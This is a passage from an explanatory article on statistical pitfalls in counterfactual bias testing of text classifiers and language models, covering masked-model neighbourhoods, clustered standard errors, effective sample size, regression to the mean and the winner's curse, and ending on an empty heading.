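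An average can hide a serious fault that rarely appears. If a hiring model rejects women only when the CV mentions a career break, and one neighbour in 1,000 mentions one, the average gap will be tiny. A search might find this case, and a single clear example is enough to show that the fault exists, but not how many applicants it would affect.

### Does the construction add bias of its own?

Zhang and colleagues state that building the neighbourhood introduces no additional bias. They accept that a masked model may propose stereotyped contexts around "he", such as "doctor" or "driving", but argue that these contexts affect both versions of a sentence, so their effect cancels out when the tester subtracts one output from the other. They add that the construction method uses no information about the classifier's task, which would make it hard for the method to widen the difference between the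 two outputs.

The argument works if the model's gap is the same in every sentence, as it is for a model that never reacts to identity, whose gap is always zero. The average is then the same whatever contexts the masked model proposes. If the gap depends on the context, though, how often each context appears can change the size and even the sign of the average, even though the construction doesn't create the gaps themselves. With the gaps from the earlier example, +0.06 for nurses and −0.06 for surgeons, a masked model that proposes surgeons 80% of the time gives a neighbourhood bias of −0.036, and one that proposes nurses 80% of the time gives +0.036.

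Masked models propose different words around men and women. Hugging Face, which distributes DistilBERT, warns that the model's predictions can be biased and that it inherits some of the bias of BERT, the larger model used to train it. In Hugging Face's course page *Bias and limitations*, BERT completes "This man works as a" with lawyer, carpenter, doctor, waiter and mechanic, and the same sentence about a woman with nurse, waitress, teacher, maid and prostitute. The difference extends beyond occupations. *UnMASKed* (2024) found that BERT associated "led", "wrote" and "successfully" with men, while a multilingual version of BERT was more balanced on "successfully". Two testers who built neighbourhoods with these two models could therefore get different averages for the same classifier.

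In Zhang and colleagues' gender tests, the seeds contained the male term, so the masked model generated all the replacements to fit a male context. A tester could check whether this matters by changing the male term in the seeds to "she", building a second set of neighbourhoods, and measuring the gap in the same direction as before. If the two average gaps are close, the contexts made little difference; if not, neither average is a good summary on its own.

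The choice of contexts can also change which of two models looks more biased. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) made small changes to two gender-bias benchmarks. One tests whether a model infers from a sentence such as "The doctor bought a bagel" that a man bought it. Negating the verbs ("did not buy") lowered one older model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its ranking against another model. The other benchmark measures how often a program changes its answer about whom a pronoun refers to when "he" is swapped with "she". Adding a clause or an adjective to its sentences reversed the order of two models. The same change could also raise measured bias in one model and lower it in another, so when a masked model chooses the words for the test sentences, its choices could make one classifier look better than another.

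Newer models' pronoun choices also depend on context. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, had popular open models choose "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair." They then put a similar sentence first, in which the customer was picking up "her" or "his" car. The customer's gender is unrelated to the mechanic's, but it became the best predictor of the pronoun the models chose for the mechanic. The models' usual tendency to follow gender stereotypes weakened or disappeared.

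Kumar and colleagues also used a mathematical test to distinguish a general shift, such as repeating the earlier pronoun, from a deeper dependence on context. In 19% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, a general shift could not explain the results. This experiment measured which gender the models assigned, not how they treated a person whose gender was stated, so it doesn't show that counterfactual gaps vary to the same degree. But it gives another reason to block gendered words when building neighbours, because a pronoun for one person can affect how a model handles another.

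The test set, the masked model, the cutoff and k therefore determine which sentences neighbourhood bias averages over. Each sentence counts once, however common or rare it is in ordinary text, so this average isn't the model's average bias in such text.

### Contexts written by experts

People can also write the extra sentences. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well to make small edits to its test examples that usually changed the correct answer. A contrast set is the group of edited examples around one original. For film reviews, this meant rewriting a negative review as a positive one with as few changes as possible. A BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. Human accuracy hardly changed (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews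 were not simply harder or badly written.

Contrast sets test accuracy, so every edited example needs a correct label. A neighbourhood test needs no labels, so a program can produce hundreds of thousands of sentences for it. Experts took one to three minutes per contrast set edit for most datasets, or about 17 to 50 hours per 1,000, but they can choose contexts that matter for the task and reject nonsense. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing the examples, since that would bias them towards that model's weaknesses. They also say that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", meaning that the sets can reveal a fault but can't confirm that there is none.

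A bias tester could combine the two ideas by having experts write a positive and a negative version of each sentence and swapping the identity term in both. The average gap would still depend on which contexts the experts chose, but they could explain their choices.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can change several words consistently, which a one-word swap cannot do. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, gave Google's LaMDA model real online comments and instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In a comment about headscarves and Muslim women, it changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the women to Jewish men. This method extends the swap to more words, whereas a neighbourhood keeps the swap fixed and varies the context around it.

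Fryer and colleagues compared this use of a language model with replacement from a word list on 200 comments that mentioned Islam. Three of the researchers judged whether each result was fluent, had lost all reference to Islam, and kept the original's toxicity label and enough of its meaning. The language model's results met all these conditions in 62.3% of cases, and the word list's in 84.5%. Among the pairs that met them, the language model's rewrites lowered the toxicity score by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.08 for the word list.

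The larger shift from rewriting may reflect the choice of replacements rather than a more sensitive test. The word list always replaced Islam with Christianity, while the language model might replace it with another religion, a political group or nothing at all. If the classifier gives high toxicity scores to any mention of religion, replacing Islam with Christianity will change the score much less than removing religion altogether. Deleting the religious words lowered the score by 0.17. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats all religions somewhat alike, and their results fit that explanation.

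Rewrites also need checking, since more than a third of them were unusable. Newer models still have this problem. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) had a language model paraphrase pairs of template sentences and kept a pair only if both paraphrases still contained their identity terms. Most pairs failed, leaving 208. The study measured how clearly the models' internal activity, rather than their answers, separated the two groups. The separation was about half as large on the paraphrases as on the templates, which suggests that very regular sentences can exaggerate an effect.

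### Sampling from a stated distribution

A tester who can't examine every prompt can define a way to draw prompts at random and estimate how often the model fails on them. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with a pair of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. They put the same random prefix in front of both prompts and use an automatic detector to decide whether the model's two answers show bias. After repeating this with 50 independently drawn prefixes, they use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a range for the probability of an unbiased result. Ranges calculated this way contain the true probability at least 95% of the time.

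If all 50 draws are unbiased, the lower end of the range is 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.93. A perfect result therefore still allows for bias in up to 7% of draws. To raise the lower end to 0.99, the tester would need about 370 draws, all unbiased.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models with prefixes made of random tokens. On 250 pairs of prompts about gender and occupations, every model had an average range of about 0.92 or 0.93 to 1.0. On 48 pairs about racial stereotypes, the average range was 0.93 to 1.0 for GPT-4 and 0.71 to 0.92 for Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023. Without any prefix, Vicuna-13B's answers were unbiased 88.7% of the time, which is inside that range, so there is little sign that the random text made the model more biased. Prefixes based on text written to get around safety training produced much lower ranges for some models.

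Chaudhary and colleagues describe this as a test of average behaviour. They point out that an attack that finds a few terrible answers doesn't show how common such answers are. Neighbourhood bias differs from the synonym search in the same way, but their method also measures how uncertain the estimate is. However, the detector only labels each pair of answers as biased or unbiased, so the range doesn't show the direction or size of the bias, while neighbourhood bias shows both.

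The guarantee applies only to prompts drawn in the stated way. Very few people begin a question with random tokens, so a good result with such prefixes is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The guarantee also depends on the detector, whose verdicts matched human judgements in 76% of cases in the gender test. The range doesn't account for the detector's errors, and drawing more prompts would only narrow it around the rate at which the detector reports no bias.

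## What did the first neighbourhood experiment find, and how much evidence did it contain?

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used their neighbourhoods to look for gender bias in a small sentiment classifier. For most pairs of gendered words, the female term got the more positive score. They tested more than two million sentences, but a program had generated all of them from 34 originals, so the experiment contains far less evidence than two million independent sentences would provide.

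### Two classifiers and a filtered test set

The classifier was a single-layer LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier words. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the film reviews in SST-2, and it reached 82.9% accuracy. That was modest even then, since a BERT classifier in the same paper reached 92.7%. They also trained a second LSTM of the same design on data that included gender-swapped reviews. Its accuracy was 82.45%, or about four fewer correct sentences out of 872. If the first model's reactions came from an uneven mix of reviews about men and women, the second model should react less.

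The researchers wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could reveal a bias that the test sentences themselves did not show. For each pair of terms, they therefore kept only the test sentences whose absolute gap in probability was below 0.005. A sentence that went from 0.950 to 0.954 after the swap stayed in this filtered set, and one that went from 0.950 to 0.956 dropped out. Here is what remained for six of the pairs, and how many neighbours the program made from those sentences at k = 3:

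| Pair | Original sentences | Neighbours | Neighbours per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| he, she | 5 | 325,401 | 65,080 |
| his, her | 4 | 255,245 | 63,811 |
| him, her | 4 | 233,803 | 58,451 |
| men, women | 3 | 192,504 | 64,168 |
| man, woman | 3 | 222,981 | 74,327 |
| actor, actress | 2 | 141,780 | 70,890 |
| All pairs, including those not listed | 34 | 2,317,635 | 68,166 |

There may be fewer than 34 different sentences, because a sentence with one "he" and one "his" qualifies for two pairs.

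The average gaps were tiny on the original sentences, as the filter guaranteed. On the neighbours, most pairs had a clearly positive average gap for the first model, meaning that changing the male term to the female one raised the probability of "positive". The averages were smaller for the model trained on gender-swapped reviews, which makes it less likely that the gaps arose only because the generated sentences were odd enough to produce them in any classifier. But the paper describes only one model of each kind, and two networks trained on identical data can differ somewhat by chance.

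### From two sentences to 141,780

Zhang and colleagues looked most closely at "actor" and "actress". The average gap for this pair was negative on the two original sentences, slightly positive at k = 1, and larger at k = 2 and k = 3. Both original gaps had to be smaller than 0.005, so the starting average was practically zero and a small shift was enough to change its sign.

The paper prints 15 neighbours of the sentence about a lead actor who is out of their depth. In one with three changed words, the film has "a lifetime-channel combination comedy plot", and changing "actor" to "actress" raises the probability of "positive" from 52% to 64%. In another, the actor "operates regardless of their depth", and the probability rises from 30% to 48%. In a third, where the actor "falls out of their depth", the probability stays at 7%. Across all 15, the swap raises the rounded probability in ten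 and leaves it unchanged in five.

All 15 sentences have the same parent, which weakens the evidence for the apparent consistent preference for "actress". The parent may not belong to the filtered set either. Its rounded probability goes from 5% to 6%, so it could have passed the filter only if the exact values were just below and just above 5.5%.

### Results without the filter

The researchers also measured the gender pairs on the full test set. Most pairs had a positive average both on the original sentences and on the neighbours at k = 3, so an ordinary swap test on all the available sentences would have found bias in the same direction as the neighbourhood test.

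Zhang and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the neighbourhoods of the filtered sentences revealed the model's real bias. The agreement does make a general preference for female terms more believable, especially since several word pairs show the same preference. But these results are not independent. The filtered sentences are part of the full test set, all the measurements come from one trained model, and "he", "his" and "him" are closely related words that the model probably handles in similar ways.

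The model trained on gender-swapped reviews still had some bias on the full test set. The researchers think this is because "her" is ambiguous, which made some of their automatic swaps in the training data wrong.

They ran the same test on terms for nationality, religion and sexual orientation. The notable exception was the negative gap for "gay" and "straight", the pair affected by the phrase "straight to video". Both words appeared mostly in negative training examples, 65% (37 out of 57) for "gay" and 80% for "straight", so the swap replaced a somewhat negative word with a more negative one.

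### Why the neighbours are not separate observations

The 141,780 sentences at k = 3 all come from the same two examples as the original actor/actress result. Zhang and colleagues call that result unreliable because it was based on two examples, and they contrast it with the larger set. The sentence about the lead actor has 20 tokens, counting punctuation, so a neighbour with three changes keeps 17 of them, and any two such neighbours share at least 14. If something in the original wording makes the classifier react strongly to "actress", most of the neighbours will contain it too.

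Ecologists use the term pseudoreplication for treating such measurements as independent. Similarly, a pollster who asked two voters 70,000 questions each would learn a lot about those two voters but little about other voters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the idea to model evaluation and recommends analysing results item by item.

A simple model makes the problem precise. Write the gap for neighbour j of seed i as

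gap = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average gap over all seeds the tester might have drawn, aᵢ is how far this seed's own average departs from μ, and eᵢⱼ is how far the individual neighbour departs from its seed's average. Let the variance of a between seeds be τ² and the variance of e within a seed be ω². With S seeds and m neighbours for each, the variance of the overall average is

τ²/S + ω²/(Sm).

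Increasing the number of neighbours, m, shrinks only the second part, because the first part depends on the number of seeds.

The within-seed correlation ρ = τ²/(τ² + ω²) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between seeds. It also equals the correlation between the gaps of two neighbours of the same seed. Rearranging the formula gives the effective sample size, the number of independent sentences that would pin down the average equally well:

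effective sample size = Sm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The denominator is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that sample people in groups, such as several members of one household.

For the actor/actress pair, S is 2 and m is 70,890. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is about 7,090, so the 141,780 sentences provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones (141,780 / 7,090).

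An effective sample size of 20 is still ten times the two original sentences, but almost all of that gain comes from the first hundred neighbours of each seed. Those alone would have given an effective sample size of 18, and the other 141,580 sentences raised it by two. The gain levels off because, with ρ at 0.1, a seed and its neighbours can never be worth more than 1/ρ = 10 independent sentences. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for groups of related human ratings.

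### How large is the correlation really?

The value of 0.1 for ρ is an assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The two actor/actress neighbourhoods would provide as much evidence as about 200 independent sentences if ρ were 0.01, four if it were 0.5, and just over two if it were 0.9.

Other evaluations have measured correlations over nearly this whole range. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 answers to 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is closer to a neighbourhood test in one respect, because a program generated its industrial maintenance questions from a set of rules, about 45 per rule. The correlation there was 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the model, which made the whole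 benchmark equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions.

By that standard, a correlation of 0.1 seems to favour Zhang and colleagues. However, these studies measured how similar the answers or scores were, while a counterfactual test measures the gap between the scores for two versions of a sentence. Anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out, so the gaps can be much less correlated than the scores.

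For example, the hiring audit *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 24,024 pairs of applications with "Black" and "white" names, four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the 14 models tested, answered yes for the white name 2.12 percentage points more often. The 95% interval, which allows for correlation within a posting, is 1.82 to 2.43. Recalculating it from the paper's counts of pairs with differing answers (953 favoured the white name and 443 the Black name), as if all pairs were independent, gives the same interval, so the gaps within a posting were practically uncorrelated.

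Neighbours of one seed probably resemble each other more than the four pairs that shared a job posting in the audit. The posting gave little more than the firm, job title, place and date, and each pair had its own CV, whereas neighbours share most of their text. With tens of thousands of neighbours per seed, even if ρ were only 0.003, the 141,780 sentences would still be worth no more than about 660 independent sentences. The same correlation would make almost no difference with four pairs per posting.

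### The average for these seeds and the average for other seeds

The 141,780 neighbours give an almost exact average gap for the neighbourhoods of the two original sentences, and the correlation doesn't matter for that purpose. However, a tester who wants to know how the classifier treats actors and actresses in film reviews generally has a sample of only two sentences.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance published by the US standards agency NIST. They separate a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's online summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in the wider population,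 because the second comparison must also account for the benchmark's particular selection of questions.

The guidance also shows that two tests with the same average can need different kinds of extra data. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their results varied more from one question to another. Writing new questions would therefore improve the estimate for the table problems, while repeating the existing questions would help more with the logic problems. For a neighbourhood test, the equivalent step is to compare the variation between seeds with the variation among each seed's neighbours before generating more sentences.

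### Standard errors clustered by seed

Clustered standard errors use the data to account for how similar the members of each group are, so a tester does not have to guess the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends them whenever the questions in an evaluation come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text.

A rough version of the calculation for a neighbourhood test subtracts the overall average from every gap, adds up the results within each seed, keeping the minus signs, and squares each total. It then adds the squares, divides by the square of the number of sentences, and takes the square root. If neighbours of a seed tend to depart from the average in the same direction, their departures add up and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the departures mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.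 When every seed has the same number of neighbours, averaging the gaps for each seed and treating those averages as the data gives nearly the same answer.

In Miller's examples from Anthropic's models, the correction ranged from large to trivial. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller advises evaluators to report the number of groups next to the number of questions. For the neighbourhood experiment, this would mean writing "2,317,635 sentences from 34 seeds", which gives readers a much better idea of how much evidence there was.

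In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used this method in a counterfactual test. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and removed other clues such as a mention of a husband. Eight language models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. When calculating uncertainty, the researchers treated all eight versions of an application as one cluster. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones.

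This experiment uses many originals and few versions of each, the opposite of the actor/actress test. Its 6,408 dossiers are less than a twentieth of the number of actor/actress sentences, but they cover the qualifications and interview answers of 801 real people, so the average doesn't depend on one or two unusual applicants. However, the average only describes applicants to one school district.

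The researchers sampled names as well as applications, with 20 names for each combination of race and gender. A model might react to one particular name rather than to the group, and clustering by application doesn't account for that. The *Supplemental Material* for the published version of the study, which covers eleven models, therefore reports a second analysis that allows each name to have its own effect. The name effects were small, and the estimated differences between groups hardly changed.

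*Who Gets Named* points out that when several models answer the same prompts, the shared prompts make a comparison between the models more precise. Widening the margin of error by the design effect would then move it in the wrong direction. The same applies to the two versions of a sentence in a swap test, so the tester should subtract one version's result from the other's and then cluster the gaps by seed.

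### Two clusters are too few

Clustered standard errors cannot rescue the actor/actress result. Suppose the average gap is +0.07 in one seed's neighbourhood and +0.03 in the other's, and that the standard deviation over all the gaps is about 0.10. These figures are invented, but they show how much the treatment of the data matters:

| Treatment of the 141,780 gaps | Standard error | 95% interval for the average gap |
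|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.0003 | +0.0495 to +0.0505 |
| Two clusters, correlation known to be 0.1 | 0.022 | +0.006 to +0.094 |
| Two seed averages, variation between seeds estimated from them | 0.020 | −0.20 to +0.30 |

The last interval is so wide because two values are too few to estimate well how much seeds vary. The usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval is appropriate only when the tester knows the variation well. With two values the multiplier is 12.7, and even that is correct only if the seed averages follow a normal distribution. The effective sample size of 20 is therefore optimistic in a second way, because it treats ρ as known.

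Common shortcuts also fail here. With two seeds, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 0.014 instead of 0.020 because it doesn't correct for the small number of clusters. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, uses a bootstrap that redraws whole clusters at random and recalculates the average each time. This is sensible with many seeds, but with two, a redraw can only produce the first seed twice, the second seed twice, or one of each, so the interval would run from +0.03 to +0.07. An interval between two random observations contains their distribution's median only half the time.

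*GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters as the minimum for standard clustered errors. It warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Even the whole filtered set falls short of 50, with 34 seeds spread over all the pairs. *Position* (2025) warns against the usual normal approximation for small evaluations. It finds that the approximation can also fail with clustered questions, and offers a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly. Such a model can use reasonable assumptions about how much seeds vary, but with two seeds those assumptions would largely determine the answer.

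The better solution is to find more seeds. With the same invented standard deviation of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.1, two seeds with 70,890 neighbours each give a standard error of 0.022. Using 34 seeds with only ten neighbours each reduces it to 0.0075, about a third as large, and takes 340 sentences instead of 141,780. The tester could take the extra seeds from any film reviews that mention an actor, labelled or not, rather than only from the few in the SST-2 test set.

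## What goes wrong when the evaluation subset is chosen by the size of the measured effect?

If a tester evaluates a model only on sentences with unusually small gaps, other sentences will tend to show larger gaps, and the reverse is true if the tester picks sentences with unusually large gaps. Either change can look like a discovery about the model, even though selection may explain all of it. The 2021 neighbourhood experiment is open to this objection because Zhang and colleagues kept only test sentences with gaps close to zero, then measured how the average gap changed as they altered more words.

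### Neighbours of sentences with no gap

Cases picked for an unusually high or low value on one measurement tend to be closer to the average on another, imperfectly related measurement. This is called regression to the mean. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, discuss eight students who failed a language test, took a refresher course and then sat an equivalent test. Their average rose from 57.4 to 60.4, which looks like a benefit from the course (p = 0.04). But only students with low scores took the course, and some had probably scored below their usual level the first time. If the average for all students was 75, as an earlier analysis assumed, regression to the mean could explain the improvement (p = 0.16).

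In a neighbourhood test, the two measurements are the gap of a seed sentence and the gap of one of its neighbours. Suppose that both have the same average B and the same spread, that the correlation between them is r, and that the relation is linear. If a seed has gap x, the expected gap of its neighbours is

B + r(x − B),

which is the formula Ostermann and colleagues give for repeated measurements. For a seed with a gap of zero, this becomes

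B − rB = (1 − r)B.

If the model has an average bias of B = 0.04, the neighbours of zero-gap seeds should therefore have these average gaps:

| Correlation r | Expected gap of the neighbours |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0.040 |

A sentence's gap depends partly on how the model generally treats the two terms and partly on the other words in the sentence. If the model usually favours "she" but a particular sentence has no gap, its other words must be offsetting that preference. Replacing some of those words weakens the offset, so the gap tends to move back towards 0.04.

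The formula needs a correction if the neighbours' gaps and the seeds' gaps have different spreads. The slope is then r times the neighbours' spread divided by the seeds' spread. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives an example in which the correlation between parents' and children's heights is 0.5, but the standard deviation is 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children. The slope is 0.7, so a parent 2 inches above average can expect a child 1.4 inches above average. If the neighbours' gaps were twice as spread out as the seeds' gaps and r were 0.5, the slope would be 1, and the neighbours of zero-gap seeds would average zero too. With the same r and an even wider spread, their average would be negative. The formula (1 − r)B is a reasonable guess at what selection does, but its accuracy depends on the data.

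### The flat start of the 2021 experiment

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter guaranteed a near-zero average at k = 0. Regression to the mean would also produce the rise that followed. A neighbour with one changed word is nearly identical to its seed, so their gaps should be highly correlated, and each further change should weaken the correlation. If the correlation were 0.8 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2 and 0.2 at k = 3, a model with a bias of 0.04 would show averages of 0, 0.008, 0.020 and 0.032 as k went from 0 to 3. These correlations are invented, but the curve has roughly the same shape as the one for "actor" and "actress". Zhang and colleagues call that pair's change of sign surprising, but the average should be expected to move away from zero after such a filter. The full test set had already shown a bias for most pairs, and the filter removed the sentences that showed it.

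*Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a similar filter that psychologists have used for over a century. To show that people can learn or perceive something unconsciously, researchers measure both performance and awareness, keep only the participants who show no awareness, and check whether they still perform above chance. Shanks simulated 200 participants whose scores on both measures came from a single underlying variable plus random error, so nobody could have unconscious knowledge. The average performance score was 101, where 0 means no knowledge. Participants with an awareness score of zero or below still averaged 64 on performance, because most of them had some awareness and had scored low on that measure through random error.

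Shanks also discusses an experiment on eye-blink conditioning, in which people learn to blink at a sound that comes before a puff of air. The supposedly unaware participants showed conditioning in a version where the correlation between awareness and conditioning was about zero, but not in a version where it was about 0.7, as (1 − r)B predicts.

The comparison is a little unfair to Zhang and colleagues, because the bias in their classifier was probably real. They designed the filter as a stress test, and for most pairs the neighbourhoods still recovered the sign seen on the full test set. They could have failed to do so if the neighbours had been too similar to their seeds, which would have kept their gaps near zero, or if the generated sentences had been mostly nonsense, which could have moved the average in either direction.

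Regression to the mean favours the method here, because the gaps move back towards the classifier's own average. Their sign is therefore informative, but their size is too small, by half if r is 0.5. The experiment gives some evidence that neighbourhoods can make up for a small, unlucky set of seeds. It gives much weaker evidence that neighbourhoods can reveal biases missed by ordinary test sets, because this bias had to be hidden deliberately.

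### Confident predictions pass the filter more easily

The rise could also occur because the same change in log-odds produces a smaller probability gap near 0 and 1, so a filter that selects small gaps keeps mostly confident predictions. Suppose every gender swap raises the log-odds by exactly 0.2. The gap is then below 0.005 only for sentences whose probability starts below about 0.023 or above about 0.972. If the model is less confident about the neighbours of these sentences, their gaps will be wider even though the swap still raises the log-odds by 0.2.

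The printed neighbours of the sentence about the lead actor offer a rough check. These are the averages for the five sentences at each distance, calculated from the rounded percentages in Zhang and colleagues' paper:

| Changed words | Probability of "positive" with "actor" | Gap after swapping in "actress" | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the seed) | 5% | +1.0 points | +0.19 |
| 1 | 13% | +3.2 points | +0.17 |
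| 2 | 19% | +2.8 points | +0.21 |
| 3 | 35% | +8.4 points | +0.35 |

The classifier's confidence that the review is negative falls steadily. By three changed words, the gap in probability is more than eight times the seed's, while the log-odds shift has not quite doubled. For this seed, the loss of confidence seems to explain most of the rise in the gap. But each row has only five neighbours, and the seed's own shift could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4 because of rounding.

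Both explanations can be true, and a tester could separate them by looking at the unfiltered sentences. Because those sentences were not chosen by their gaps, regression to the mean would not raise their average gap between k = 0 and k = 3, but a loss of confidence could. If the average gap rose in probability but not in log-odds, squeezing would be the likely cause.

### Signed and absolute gaps after the filter

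If the model's signed gaps average zero, the filter alone does not push the average in either direction. In that case B = 0, so (1 − r)B is zero whatever the correlation, and the gaps for neighbours of zero-gap seeds should also average zero. A clear positive average on many independent seeds would need another explanation, such as the masked model's choice of contexts.

The same filter is badly misleading when applied to absolute gaps. Suppose a model's gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, for seeds and neighbours alike. The average absolute gap is then 0.040. If a tester keeps only seeds with an absolute gap below 0.005, the absolute gaps of those seeds average about 0.0025. Their neighbours' absolute gaps average 0.024 if the correlation r between seed and neighbour gaps is 0.8, 0.035 if it is 0.5, and 0.039 if it is 0.2.

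The model reacts slightly less to gender in the neighbouring sentences than in ordinary test sentences, and it favours neither gender on average. Yet the tester might report that its reaction is 10 to 16 times as strong just outside the test set. The model would be biased under a strict definition of fairness that limits the gap on every sentence, but that bias would be just as visible in the original test set.

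Flip rates have the same problem. If a tester keeps only the sentences whose label stays the same after the swap, the flip rate starts at zero and cannot go down. Any flip in a neighbour will then look like a weakness the test set missed.

### The largest of many estimates

Testers choose large effects more often than small ones because they are looking for bias. Reporting the largest of several noisy estimates at face value tends to overstate the effect, an error called the winner's curse.

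Suppose a tester tests 50 pairs of identity terms on a model that has no bias on any of them, and estimates the average gap for each pair with a standard error of 0.02. The largest absolute estimate will average about 0.05, or 2.5 standard errors. Tested on its own, a gap of that size has a p-value of about 0.01. If the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 pairs reaches p < 0.05 is 92%.

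The problem remains if some of the biases are real. Suppose the true gaps for the 50 pairs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as the standard error. Noise then accounts for half the variance of the estimates. The largest estimate will be about 0.07, but the true gap for that pair will be only about 0.035 on average. A second tester who repeats the experiment with new sentences will probably find a gap in the same direction but about half as large. The first tester may mistakenly attribute the difference to a fix by the developer.

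Pairs of terms are only one of the things that testers can choose in this way:

- **Sentences.** A tester picks seeds with an average gap of 0.20 from a test set where the average is 0.04, and builds neighbourhoods around them. If r is 0.5 and the spreads are equal, the neighbours will average 0.12. The bias seems to fade as the sentences move away from the test set, but this happens only because the tester started from extreme cases.
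- **Groups.** A tester estimates average scores for ten nationalities, each with a standard error of 0.02, and reports the difference between the best- and worst-treated. Even if the model treats all ten alike, that difference will be about 0.06 on average.
- **Contexts.** A tester estimates the gap in 100 occupations, each with a standard error of 0.05, and then sorts them into those where the model favours women and those where it favours men. With no real effect in any occupation, the two sets will average about +0.04 and −0.04. On new sentences, both will average about zero.

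The last case is the reason for choosing categories such as nurses and surgeons before looking at the gaps.

Biologists have the same problem when they recheck only the genes that seemed to respond most strongly in an experiment. *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments* attributes this strategy's poor accuracy to regression to the mean, which is stronger when the two measurements are less correlated and when the chosen values are more extreme.

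### Sentences with exact gaps

An ordinary classifier has fixed weights, so it gives the same sentence the same probability every time. If changing "actor" to "actress" in a sentence raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.48, repeating the test will give the same result. This gap contains no measurement noise, so a tester who wants to know only about that sentence doesn't need to correct it.

The error comes from treating a chosen sentence as typical of others. In the example with 50 pairs, a standard error of 0.02 would describe how much the average gap changes when the tester draws different sentences. Shanks shows why regression to the mean can occur without random error. Two measurements can have a part in common, while each also has a part of its own. Researchers who select cases with an extreme value on one measurement tend to get cases where the part unique to that measurement is extreme.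 For a seed sentence, this unique part is the effect of words that the neighbours no longer contain.

One example is the language benchmark *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), for which linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages to trick language models into misjudging the grammar. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five panel models got it wrong. The researchers ran the panel at temperature 0, which almost eliminates randomness, so a model that misjudged a sentence once would nearly always misjudge it again.

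The selection still distorted the scores. For each developer with a model on the panel, Burkert and colleagues rescored all the models on sentences that had qualified without that developer's panel model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to other models, and those from DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07 each. The selection also lowered the scores of two newer Grok models from xAI that had not been on the panel, presumably because they make some of the same mistakes as the Grok model that was. Scores for Google's and OpenAI's models hardly changed, even though both companies had a model on the panel.

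In a bias test, this matters most when a developer compares a retrained model with the old one. Suppose the developer picks the sentences with the largest gaps in the old model, averaging 0.20, and tests the new model on them. Both models have an average gap of 0.04 on sentences in general, and their gaps on the same sentence have a correlation of 0.6. The new model will average about 0.136 on the chosen sentences. The developer could report that retraining cut the bias by a third, when it only moved the bias to different sentences.

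When a language model samples its answers, the gap measured for each text is also noisy. Suppose a model answers yes to each job application half the time, whatever the applicant's name, and a tester runs each application ten times with a man's name and ten times with a woman's. The difference between the two shares of yes answers has a standard error of 0.22. Among 100 such applications, the largest difference will be about 0.6, for example two yes answers for one name and eight for the other. That application would make a shocking example in a report, but the difference would probably disappear if the tester ran it again.

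### A measured case from SkillsBench

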